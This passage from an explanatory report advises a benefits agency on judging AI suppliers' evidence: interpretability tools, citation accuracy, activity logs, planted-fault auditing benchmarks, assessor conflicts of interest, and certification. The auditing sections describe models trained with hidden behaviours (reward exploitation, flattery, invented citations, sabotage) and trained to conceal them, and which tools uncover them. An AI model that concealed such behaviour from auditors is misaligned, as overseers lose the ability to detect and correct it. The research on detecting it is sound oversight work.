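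A better test of the features is whether they help anyone do something useful. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran this test on 113 sets of yes-or-no questions about texts, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page. They trained small classifiers to answer from a language model's activations. For each set, they picked the best of five ordinary methods, then picked again with sparse autoencoders as an added option. They picked the autoencoders for 14 sets, but average accuracy on new cases fell slightly. The autoencoders also brought no meaningful improvement when examples were scarce, unbalanced or mislabeled. When the new texts differed from the training texts, for instance in language, the autoencoders often did worse than a standard statistical method. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind also reported a negative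 result when they used autoencoders to detect harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts.

Some results favor sparse autoencoders. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) turned up individual features to make a model write about particular topics, a task on which simple methods had beaten sparse autoencoders in an earlier benchmark. They matched the features to tags that people had given posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, instead of using labels written by a language model. Performance rose close to that of a reference method that retrains part of the model, although asking the model to write about the topic still worked better. Poor labels may therefore explain some of the earlier failures, which matters to a buyer because the caseworker would see the labels.

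*Position* (2025), which defends the method, notes that the negative results involve concepts the researchers had chosen in advance. Sparse autoencoders have done better at discovering unexpected concepts, such as those that predict whether people engage with a news headline. If this is right, the panel would be more useful to an auditor looking for leads than to a caseworker checking one draft.

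### Citations and activity logs

An assistant that cites sources usually searches a collection of documents, adds passages to the model's input, and has the model write an answer with references. This lets a caseworker look up the rule behind a statement, which the other two displays don't allow. But a correct-looking citation doesn't prove that the model used the source. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes work by van Dort and Heuss, who found that whether one model attached a citation was separable from whether the statement came from the cited passage.

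A caseworker who clicks on a few links may also overestimate how accurate an AI-written report is. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) examined AI research tools that write reports from web sources. For the strongest models, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% led to relevant content, but only 39% to 77% of the cited claims were accurate according to the source. This accuracy fell by about 42% on average as two leading models went from 2 to 150 searches and other tool calls. Wu and colleagues (2025) found that about 30% of the individual statements by GPT-4o with web search lacked support in the cited sources.

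An assistant that draws on a few hundred pages of the agency's own guidance may do much better than tools that search the whole web. To find out, the agency can pick 200 cited statements at random and have caseworkers read each cited passage to check whether it supports the whole statement and whether the rule was in force on the date of the application. The agency should also count statements without citations, since an assistant could otherwise score well by citing sources only for statements that are easy to support.

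Another language model could do this check more cheaply, but it would need testing first, like any automated grader. In *GhostCite* (2026), 13 models judged whether 100 bibliographic references were valid. They were right 38% of the time on average, below the 50% expected from guessing. Models may do better or worse at judging whether a reference supports a statement, which is a different task.

Activity logs list what the assistant did, such as which files it opened and which messages it sent. Researchers seem to have studied them much less than citations. A log is most credible if separate software records each action as it happens. If the model writes the log afterwards, the log is generated text and can be wrong in the same ways as the model's other output. To check a log, the agency can give the assistant 50 tasks in a test copy of the agency's case system, then compare the log with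 the system's access records. Even a complete log shows only what the assistant did, so to learn why, the agency would still need to edit prompts and see how the assistant's actions change.

### Planting a fault and looking for it

The most convincing evidence that a tool helps auditors comes from tests with planted faults, like those used for image explanations. People who don't know what the fault is examine the model with or without the tool, and researchers count how often they find it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran a trial of this kind using a model with a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in the system that scored its answers. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective.

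Four teams are too few to measure what a tool contributes. If three of four teams succeeded with a tool and one of four without it, a gap at least that large in the tool's favor would occur about 24% of the time even if the tool were useless. People also can't repeat the trial once they know the answer. Researchers have therefore started to use AI agents as investigators. In 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that one such agent found 7 of 10 planted behaviors.

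Sheshadri and colleagues turned the idea into a large benchmark. They trained 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favoring Russia's interests. They also trained the models not to reveal the behavior when asked. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, and ended each investigation with ten guesses about the behavior. An investigation counted as a success if any guess was right.

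| What the agent had, besides ordinary chat | Successful investigations |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Records of test conversations from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Internal changes meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |
| A helper model that wrote varied openings for the model's replies | 51.6% |
| A helper model that got the model to write users' messages | 53.2% |
| A helper model that had the model continue plain text | 58.0% |

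The three best tools needed no access to the model's internals. Internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models that had learned their behavior from documents describing it and had the weaker training against revealing it. With stronger training against revealing the behavior, internal tools lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders brought little benefit overall, but for a model biased against AI regulation, they raised the agent's successes from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16, although three other tools reached 14 or 15.

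Some tools failed because the agent didn't use them well. When it had no helper model, the agent never tried continuing plain text in two thirds of the investigations that offered this option. In other cases it followed false leads, because models with the "honesty" changes often described faults they didn't have. The benefits agency should therefore test a tool with the people who will use it, as it would test explanations with its caseworkers.

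The benchmark is generous in allowing ten guesses, because an auditor with ten suspicions may have to investigate nine that are wrong. A trial should also include models without a planted fault. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes such a trial at Anthropic, in which a person working with an AI agent identified three models trained to sabotage the company and did not flag two harmless ones. This is encouraging, but the sabotaging models were not trained to conceal their behavior, and correctly clearing two harmless models is compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 78%.

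To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement as large as the one from 35.5% to 58.0%, a trial would need about 75 independent investigations with the tool and 75 without it, ideally spread over different models. Running that many investigations is expensive with human teams but feasible with AI agents.

The agency could adapt the design in *Pando* (2026). The researchers train a language model to follow a known yes-or-no rule about ten named fields, much like the fields in a benefit application. Every investigator gets the same ten example decisions, and some also get the tool's output for those examples. They then predict the model's decisions on new cases, and the difference in their scores measures what the tool adds to the examples. The agency could reuse the planted office rule from its test of the eligibility tool, and should add several others. In *How to train your model organism*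 (2026), three internal tools helped an AI auditor find a planted racial bias, but one made it harder to find a bias about age.

### Why natural faults may be harder to find

Researchers usually plant a fault by training a finished model on a small amount of material about one subject, which can leave an unusually strong trace. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found such traces in 33 models, even when they were processing unrelated text. If a model's activity keeps pointing to submarines during a conversation about cooking, an auditor doesn't need a very good tool to guess what the researchers planted. A fault that arises during ordinary training on a huge mixture of material would probably leave a much fainter trace.

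Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, measured how much the training method affects whether tools can identify a model's habits. They planted three harmless habits, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters, and adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. One tool they tested was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It identified the habit 41.1% of the time on average in models that had learned it directly, but only 10.8% of the time when the researchers had mixed the habit into a normal stage of training, and 16.3% in models that had learned it by imitating another model's answers. The models had only about a billion parameters each, so the exact figures may not hold for larger ones.

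The tools also worked best when they could compare the faulty model with its earlier version. An agency that buys a finished product usually doesn't have that earlier version, and a supplier's published success rate may depend on having it.

Karvonen and colleagues tested tools for reading a model's internals on behavior that nobody had planted. They collected odd responses to real users' prompts and asked an AI agent to predict whether a given edit to the prompt would change the behavior. The agent had either the conversation alone or the conversation and one of three tools: activation oracles, sparse autoencoders, or a method that describes activations in sentences. Across 1,294 predictions about Gemma-3-27B, no tool helped. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the tools changed the score by between −0.012 and +0.004, depending on the settings.

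The tools' output usually included both the cause and the behavior but hardly ever connected them. The method that writes sentences explicitly linked the two as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that did change the behavior. The study was designed to cover behavior that a simple edit can explain, and an agency can test such edits without any tool. Internal tools might still help with questions that no edit can settle, such as whether a model recognized a test without saying so, but nobody can easily check the results.

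Plain testing may find ordinary faults more easily than the benchmark suggests, because Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models to hide the behavior, whereas most ordinary faults, such as misreading a date, are not hidden. A specialized tool that finds planted faults is worth trying on the agency's own model, but failure to find them is a strong warning.

### Questions for the supplier

The numbers in this table are invented, and the agency should adjust them to how much harm a wrong draft could do.

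| Question | Answer that would count as evidence |
|---|---|
| Is the displayed reasoning the original text, a summary, or an explanation written afterwards? | Documentation for the exact version, plus 50 originals to compare with the display, or a plain statement that the supplier cannot get them |
| How often does the reasoning omit something that changed the answer? | Raw counts from edited letters like the agency's own, including edits to details that the reasoning never mentioned |
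| How do you know that the labels for internal activity are right? | Results on new passages, clearly better than those of a copy with random features |
| What does the internal panel help people do? | A trial in which staff find more errors with the panel than with ordinary chat and the same amount of time |
| How often do cited passages support the draft? | Full support for at least 190 of 200 statements that the agency picks at random |
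| What writes the activity log? | Software outside the model, with every action in 50 test tasks matching the agency's own records |
| Can auditors find planted faults with the tool? | A blind trial with and without it, using several faults, several training methods and some models without a fault |
| Does the tool need an earlier version of the model? | Separate results without one, if the agency won't have it |
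| Has the tool found a fault that nobody planted? | A case that someone confirmed by changing the input or repairing the model, with the number of false leads |

A small startup probably won't have all these answers, but the agency can edit letters and check citations itself, without access to the model's internals. The citations are a sensible place to start, because a reply that misstates a rule could cost an applicant money, and a caseworker who knows the rules can catch the error.

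## Conflicts of interest: who pays, chooses and publishes

A supplier may answer the agency's questions with a report from an outside firm. The screening company, for instance, might hand over forty pages concluding that its system is accurate and fair. The company chose the firm, paid it, told it what to test and read the draft before the agency did. Even if the firm is competent and every figure is correct, each of these facts is a reason to trust the report less. How much less is partly an empirical question, and the best evidence on it comes from factories in India.

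### How an interest gets into a finding

An assessor with a conflict of interest can produce a misleading report without lying. If the company asks five firms how they would test the system and hires the one with the gentlest method, that firm can do its work honestly and still mislead the agency. The company can also commission three reports and show the agency only the best, since each extra report is another chance at a good result.

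Payment affects the assessor more directly. Suppose an assessor charges a company €50,000 for a yearly audit, expects to keep it as a client for five years and also hopes to sell it €300,000 of advice. A critical first report puts €500,000 of future income at risk, ten times the fee for that report, even if the company never threatens to leave. Tech Policy Press cites the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing it, and ignored signs of fraud.

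An audit's scope can matter as much as its honesty. Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes an evaluator that accepts a narrow scope and issues a favorable report that customers might mistake for a broader endorsement. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would probably gain from stricter rules, but the example is realistic. When METR's researchers investigated at OpenAI, they could pursue only seven questions agreed in advance.

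If suppliers can withhold audit reports they dislike, nearly every report a buyer reads will be favorable, even if half of all audits go badly. Brundage and colleagues note that AI developers usually grant access to non-public information through individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can also substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication.

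Personal ties are harder to spot. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, describes a hypothetical evaluator who co-founded an AI company, gave his shares to his sister and left to start an evaluation organization with money from their father's charity. Their father also invested in the company. While the evaluator is assessing the company, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary. He also worries that the company won't invite him back if he criticizes it.

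The agency can turn these problems into requests:

| Arrangement | How it can distort the finding | What the agency can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier picks the assessor | It hires the most lenient firm or shows only the best report | Every firm it approached and every report it commissioned in the past two years |
| The supplier pays | Criticism may cost the assessor its next contract | The fee, any link between fee and result, and the client's share of the assessor's income |
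| The supplier sets the scope | Known weak points stay outside the test | The original terms, with anything the supplier declined to include |
| The supplier controls publication | Bad findings disappear or become milder | The full report directly from the assessor, with all changes the supplier requested |
| The supplier buys other services | The assessor protects a larger account, or checks its own advice | All business between the two in the past three years |
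| The supplier hires the assessor's staff | A reviewer hopes for a job | Past jobs and current offers for everyone on the team |

### Nonprofits have interests too

The nonprofit with the free audit framework has no screening software to sell, so it lacks the most obvious motive for a lenient verdict. But it may charge suppliers for certificates based on its framework, and few suppliers will pay for a certificate that most applicants fail to get. Its main donor may own shares in an AI company. The nonprofit may also campaign for a law requiring audits like its own, or pay the salary of a specialist who works inside the agency and later helps choose between frameworks.

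These interests don't all favor suppliers. A nonprofit that relies on a company for access has a reason to soften its criticism, while one that campaigns for stricter regulation may benefit from an alarming result. The agency should therefore ask which finding would help the organization.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, founded the nonprofit AVERI to promote independent audits of leading AI companies. The Decoder reports that it raised $7.5 million and that some of the donors work at AI companies. Brundage says these donors would like the industry to be more accountable. They may also hold shares in their employers, so it is hard to tell from their donations where their interests lie. Brundage's co-authors on *Frontier AI Auditing* include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which assess AI systems and could get more work if governments adopted the paper's proposals.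 That doesn't make the proposals wrong, since people who know how to audit AI tend to work for organizations that do it.

Others object to the nonprofits' politics. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has long supported work on AI risk. Shared beliefs are weak evidence that a measurement is wrong, particularly if others can reproduce the result. They matter more when evaluators choose which risks to study, because a group that worries mainly about catastrophes may never test whether a system wrongly denies people benefits.

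There is still a good case for giving nonprofits a role. Their mission gives them a reason to look for problems that no client has asked about, and some have expertise that few public bodies could hire. A nonprofit that sells nothing to AI companies can also publish an unwelcome result without losing revenue. But its reliance on grants is a weakness. Tech Policy Press calls philanthropic support for independent AI assessments unpredictable, and an organization that needs a new grant every year depends on its donors much as a firm depends on its clients. The agency can use the same table for nonprofits and add two questions: who are the largest donors, and do they have a stake in any company that the nonprofit assesses?

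### The Gujarat trial

Since 1996, certain highly polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to hire outside auditors to measure their emissions. Under the original rules, each plant chose and paid its auditor and could switch to another after a year. Between 2008 and 2011, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test an alternative. The trial covered 473 plants, according to J-PAL, a research network that runs randomized trials of public policies. The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to a new system and left the rest in the old one.

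The registration for *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India* describes a treatment with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of payment from the plant.
- An independent technical agency repeated a random sample of each auditor's readings, about one in five, in what the researchers called back-checks.
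- In the second year, auditors earned a bonus for accurate reports.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that auditors under the old system systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although true emissions were typically higher. Carelessness doesn't easily explain this pattern, because it would have produced errors in both directions.

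IGC's *Does improved regulatory enforcement reduce industrial pollution?* describes the reports under the new system as statistically equal to the truth. False reports of compliance fell by 80% compared with the old system, according to 3ie, an organization that supports evaluations of development programs. The plants audited under the new system also reduced their pollution.

A lottery decided which plants got the new system, so differences between the plants are unlikely to explain the results. But the trial can't show how much each part of the system contributed, because the plants got all the parts together. So a government that copied only the central pool could not count on an 80% improvement. In 2015, the regulator issued new guidelines that require random assignment of auditors, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

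### Would the same system work for AI?

The back-checks might work even better for an error rate than they did in Gujarat. A chimney's emissions can change between the first visit and the second, whereas version 4.2 of the screening system always gives the same application the same score. If the agency keeps the test cases and the tested version, it can rerun any part of the audit.

An agency can check an assessor's results without repeating the whole test. Suppose an assessor ran 1,000 applications and misreported the results of ten. If the agency reruns 200 at random, it has an 80% chance of missing each misreported result and about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of missing all ten. It would catch at least one about 89% of the time, and an assessor that expects this has much less to gain from cheating. A rerun can't reveal whether the assessor picked easy applications, so the agency should choose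 the applications for the original test itself.

Back-checks work less well when a finding depends on judgment. Two competent assessors can disagree about whether a company's safety team has enough authority, and no second measurement can show who is right. Gujarat's auditors also knew what to measure and which limit applied, whereas assessors of AI companies often help decide both, and can favor the client through those choices while reporting every result truthfully.

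Another difference is that some of the evidence an AI assessor needs, such as incident records, exists only on the company's computers. An assigned assessor with a fixed fee still depends on the company for that evidence, and has less chance than a hired one to negotiate for it beforehand. Randomly assigned assessors therefore need a right of access to it.

Assigning auditors at random is more practical for ordinary government purchases than for the advanced AI models that have received most of the attention. A regulator with hundreds of similar plants can assign auditors by lottery, but only a handful of companies develop the most advanced models, and few assessors can examine them in depth. The benefits agency's system is simpler, and many firms with good statisticians could test it.

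More accurate reports led plants to pollute less, but those reports went to a regulator. The supplier has little reason to fix the screening system if the agency keeps using it no matter what an assessor finds.

The trial is strong evidence that assessors respond to incentives, and that changing who chooses, pays and checks them can make reports more honest. It didn't measure how often AI assessors slant their findings today. Measuring that would take a similar experiment with AI audits, in which a second team repeats a random sample of the audits done under each kind of arrangement.

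### Microsoft's cloud and the assessors it paid

The US government already relies on assessors that suppliers hire and pay. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) reviews the security of cloud services before adding them to its list of authorized products. FedRAMP approves the outside firms that assess these services, but each supplier hires and pays its own assessor.

ProPublica investigated how this worked for GCC High, a set of Microsoft cloud services for sensitive government data. It used internal memos, emails, meeting minutes and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors. FedRAMP began its review in 2020 and asked Microsoft for diagrams showing where data is encrypted as it moves between servers. Reviewers considered what they received incomplete. By October 2023, after 480 hours of review and 18 technical sessions, they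 still didn't have what they wanted, and FedRAMP ended the process.

Two assessors that Microsoft had hired, Coalfire and Kratos, had shared some of these concerns. According to a former FedRAMP reviewer, both privately told FedRAMP in 2020 that it was "difficult to impossible" to get the information needed for a sufficient assessment. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to pass on negative feedback that they were unwilling to give their clients directly or put in official reports. This helped the government learn things it might otherwise have missed, but an agency that read only the official assessment could get a more favorable view than FedRAMP had.

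The companies dispute much of this. Kratos stands by its assessment and says it would never approve a product it could not fully vet. It doesn't consider its talks with FedRAMP a back channel. Microsoft says it provided comprehensive documentation and knows of no private warnings. Coalfire declined to answer questions. GSA, which houses FedRAMP, says the arrangement creates no inherent conflict for professional auditors, and that assessors should report problems as formal findings.

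Kratos also had a financial reason to keep Microsoft as a client. Microsoft told ProPublica that it had hired the firm to guide it through its initial FedRAMP and Defense Department approvals and then to carry out annual assessments. FedRAMP later put Kratos on a corrective action plan because it believed the firm should push back more on Microsoft. Kratos disagreed but gave some of its assessors more training.

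Payment explains only part of what went wrong. Any assessor would have struggled without the diagrams, and FedRAMP approved the product even though Microsoft did not pay it. A new review team concluded in 2024 that it lacked confidence in assessing the system's security. But agencies had been allowed to use GCC High during the review, and rejecting the product would have disrupted their work. FedRAMP authorized it on December 26, 2024, with conditions and a warning about unknown risks.

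Government officials had interests as well. The Justice Department had adopted GCC High early and pressed FedRAMP to approve it. Melinda Rogers, the department official who had authorized its use, joined Microsoft in 2025. Microsoft says her hiring was unrelated to those decisions and complied with all rules. There is no evidence that the prospect of a job influenced Rogers, but an agency that asks assessors about job offers should also ask its own officials.

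Dudley (2026), in *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI*, sees lessons here for government purchases of AI. One is to finish assessing a system before it becomes too important to refuse. Another is to have someone check the assessors' work, which requires staff. FedRAMP now has about two dozen employees and an annual budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade, although it is approving record numbers of products.

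### HireVue and Scale AI

HireVue sells software that assesses job applicants, including through video interviews. In January 2021, it publicized an audit it had commissioned from ORCAA, a consultancy founded by Cathy O'Neil, a prominent critic of harmful algorithms. The audit covered only ready-made assessments for people early in their careers, and critics objected that HireVue presented it as a broader endorsement. ORCAA's reputation could not prevent this because HireVue controlled the publicity. An assessor can protect itself by requiring in its contract that the client publish the audit's scope next to any quotation, and by keeping the right to correct misleading summaries.

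An assessor's independence can also change after a government has checked it. In February 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, the predecessor of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, chose Scale AI as an outside partner for evaluating AI models. Scale already had commercial ties to AI developers, since its main business was preparing their training data. In June, Meta, which also develops AI models, agreed to buy 49% of Scale, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead AI work at Meta.

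This doesn't show that Scale ever slanted an evaluation. But Meta's rivals now had reason to worry about giving Scale access to unreleased models, and readers had reason to doubt comparisons between those models and Meta's. A disclosure form that Scale signed in February would have been out of date four months later. Agencies should require assessors to report changes in ownership immediately, and should be able to replace them before the next test.

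### What the remedies cost

Disclosure is the easiest remedy to adopt, but also the easiest to get around. A buyer can use it to discount a doubtful report, but can't tell from it how large the discount should be. It also covers only what the form requires. Bak-Coleman argues that the AI Evaluator Forum's independence standard, AEF-1, misses recent employment, past consulting and pending job offers, and lets donors have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. More detailed questions could close most of those gaps, but they would add paperwork and reduce some donors' privacy.

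Cooling-off periods make people wait before they move between a company and an organization that assesses it. Brundage and colleagues want them in both directions, since a reviewer may go easy on a past employer or a future one. But much of what people know about advanced AI models comes from working at the companies that build them, so a two-year wait removes some experts from the market and leaves others with outdated knowledge.

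A ban on side services would prevent an assessor from selling advice to a company it audits. The open letter in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) similarly calls for evaluators inside leading AI companies to have no other significant business with those companies, not to have them as owners, and to receive no pay that depends on the findings. New York City's rules on hiring software define an independent auditor. A ban on all firms with other business would be far too broad, because only 84 of the 524 British assurance suppliers specialize in assurance. If the ban covers only other business with the company being audited, most of the non-specialists remain eligible for most jobs.

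Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms because these would make it harder for a supplier to look for a lenient assessor. If every assessor has to run the same minimum tests and send its full report to the buyer, the supplier gains less by choosing a lenient one. However, standard tests can miss what is unusual about a system, so assessors need the freedom to add others.

Pooled fees and neutral assignment come closest to the Gujarat system. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, fund audits with industry fees and assign auditors to companies. A serious weakness is that the fees would be opt-in. The companies with the most to hide would presumably stay out, whereas the Gujarat plants could not refuse their assigned auditor. Buyers could reduce this problem by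 accepting only audits from the clearinghouse.

A clearinghouse would also have its own interests. If a few large companies fund it through fees, they can threaten to leave. If the government runs it, an administration could favor some companies or punish others. The proposal warns of growing partisan influence on federal agencies after recent Supreme Court decisions. Published assignment rules, long-term funding and a lottery among qualified assessors would limit such pressure.

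An agency can arrange independent audits on a small scale without waiting for a national body. It finds four qualified firms, picks one at random and pays it a fixed fee from money the supplier deposits in advance. The firm sends its report to the agency and the supplier at the same time, and the supplier has ten days to submit written corrections of factual errors. Another firm repeats a fifth of the test. The supplier will probably add the cost to its price, but the agency would otherwise pay for the supplier's own audit in the same way.

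The agency could also copy Gujarat's bonus for accuracy. The bonus would depend on whether the assessor's results match the back-check rather than on whether they please anyone, so it need not conflict with the Forum's rule against pay that depends on findings.

An assessor's independence depends on its tools and evidence as well as on who pays it. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) propose grading independence from 0 to 3 on three scales. The first runs from a supplier that reviews itself to an assessor that another party appoints and pays, with enforceable access rights. The second covers whether the assessor relies on the same AI models and tools as the system it checks, and the third covers whether the supplier could have altered the evidence. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three, so an audit by a well-paid, neutral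 assessor still gets a poor grade if it relies on records the supplier could rewrite.

The second scale matters when an assessor uses a language model to grade another model's answers. Suppose the assistant that drafts the agency's letters and the AI grader each miss a share *p* of faults, and their misses have a correlation of *ρ*. The share that both miss is

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

If an AI grader and another check each miss 20% of faults and their misses are unrelated, 4% of faults get past both. At a correlation of 0.5, 12% get past both, and at a correlation of 1, 20% do, so the grader adds nothing. Adding more graders of the same kind helps little, because *n* graders are equivalent to only *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones, where *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. At a correlation of 0.5, that number is always below two. The agency should therefore ask which model the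 assessor uses as a grader, and have people rescore a sample.

### Assessors inside AI companies

In 2026, leading AI companies began letting outside assessors work inside them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes how six METR staff received access much like employees have. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announces agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed scope. The four organizations publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

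These arrangements are clearly better than reports that a company can keep secret. Assessors who spend months inside a company can follow up on surprises, and OpenAI's use of four organizations fits the Forum's recommendation to include differing viewpoints. Companies can reasonably redact trade secrets and security flaws, but an assessor should be able to say publicly when a redaction changes how readers understand a finding. Delays should have a fixed limit, since a warning that arrives after a model's release is much less useful.

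The companies still choose the assessors and decide how long they stay. Anthropic compares METR's staff to resident bank examiners, but bank examiners work for a regulator with legal powers, and a bank can't send them away for being critical. Bak-Coleman argues that the Forum's standard can't address the pressure that hopes for future access put on a current evaluation. Guaranteed access would help. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers of models that may pose systemic risks need to give external evaluators free access for testing, according to Fortune (2026). That weakens a company's leverage over assessors as a group, but not necessarily over a particular assessor, because the company could choose a different one.

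Payment has also become an issue. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that in September 2026, Anthropic said it would pay the consultancy Accenture to embed evaluators and acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic deserves credit for saying so, but the admission doesn't remove the conflict of interest. Under the Forum's conditions, a buyer would also need to know whether Accenture has other significant business with Anthropic.

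### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed an accord on controls for advanced AI models. The accord has four layers (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results.

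The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other", according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). In early December, the companies agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026, and to aim for a board committee meeting by January 31, 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

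Avani Desai notes that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts. A company could therefore keep the promise by hiring the consultancy that designed its controls. The White House published the deadlines on December 3, which left companies four weeks to hire assessors and probably favors firms they already know.

The board committee could make the arrangement more credible by choosing the auditor and controlling the fee itself, instead of leaving either to the managers under review. It could also publish the auditor's terms and a summary written by the auditor. None of these steps requires a new law. Without them, a public body should treat an accord audit as a report commissioned by the supplier.

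An accord audit also covers only a developer's controls over its most advanced models, so an agency that buys an assistant built on one of those models still has to test the assistant itself.

### Would strict rules leave too few experts?

Assessors are in short supply. Bramwell (2026), in *Column*, argues that an Illinois law on AI safety requires audits from a profession that does not yet exist. If governments excluded everyone who had recently worked for an AI company, consulted for one or taken money from a donor with AI shares, they might have few people left who understand the most advanced models. The remaining assessors could miss important faults even though they were independent.

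This is a good reason not to apply every restriction everywhere, but it doesn't justify letting suppliers choose and pay whomever they like. A conflict usually concerns a particular client. Someone who left OpenAI last year may be a poor choice to assess OpenAI but a good one to assess a startup's eligibility tool, provided the startup doesn't compete with or depend on OpenAI. A person with a conflict can also explain a system to the assessment team without choosing the tests or signing the report. Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting and consortia when no single organization has all the necessary expertise, which would allow this division of work.

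Rules can also increase the supply of assessors. An assessor that runs thorough tests has higher costs than one that only reads and approves documents, and buyers who can't tell the difference will choose the cheaper one. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) argues that a credible audit market protects careful auditors from being undercut. The argument comes from an auditor, who would benefit from such a market, but it is sound. People are more likely to train as assessors if careful work pays.

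The Gujarat reforms changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked, but did not bar anyone from the profession because of past jobs or clients. An agency with few assessors to choose from can start with similar measures. If only two firms can test the screening system and one has advised the company that sells it, the agency can hire the other and ask statisticians from another public body to repeat part of the test. If both have advised the company, the agency can still draw the sample itself, fix the fee in advance and receive the full report directly.

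## What certificates and accreditation prove about an assessor

An assessor with no stake in the result can still be bad at the job. Suppose the firm that the benefits agency picked at random sends a proposal with four logos on the last page, representing a certificate under the management standard ISO/IEC 42001, an accreditation, a staff member's credential in AI governance, and a pledge to follow a code for independent evaluators. Each is evidence of something, but none shows that the firm would notice if the screening system flagged too many sound applications.

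### The chain behind a certificate

Standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) write requirements but don't certify anyone. A certification body audits a client against those requirements and issues the certificate. An accreditation body, such as Britain's UKAS, approves the certification body to do that kind of audit. Accreditation bodies also evaluate one another, and their international association, Global ACI, lists the ones it recognizes.

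| Link | How it can fail | What the agency can check |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | It covers something other than what the agency needs to know | The exact requirement that supports the firm's claim |
| Certification body | Its auditors don't understand AI, spend too little time or go easy on a paying client | Who did the audit, how long it took and what they found |
| Accreditation body | It approved the certification body for a different standard | The scope in the accreditation body's own register |
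| Certificate | It covers another office, product or year | The scope and dates on the certificate |

The standard for testing AI systems may not be finished. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* describes a newly proposed standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, for benchmarking and red teaming generative AI (red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave). The standard is meant to make test results easier to reproduce and compare. Until testers have such a standard, a certification body has little to audit their methods against.

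A sound certificate can also cover much less than people may assume from its logo. An outside auditor has examined the security controls of METR, the nonprofit that investigated at OpenAI. METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025) gives the auditor's opinion on one software platform as of August 1, 2025, and warns that controls may become inadequate as conditions change. The report helps companies judge whether METR can keep their secrets, but it has no bearing on whether METR's evaluations are right.

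### Certifying management, a product or a person

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organization uses to manage its AI. The Singapore Accreditation Council's *Launch of ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme* (2025) describes requirements for establishing, maintaining and continually improving such systems. In practice, a certified organization has to assess risks, keep records, audit itself and correct the problems it finds.

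Under ISO/IEC 42001, an organization largely sets its own targets. Suppose the screening company decides that wrongly flagging 10% of sound applications is acceptable, measures the rate every quarter and investigates whenever it goes higher. An auditor could find that this meets the standard, and the certificate would be valid. The benefits agency, whose limit is 5%, would still have to reject a system that wrongly flagged 10%.

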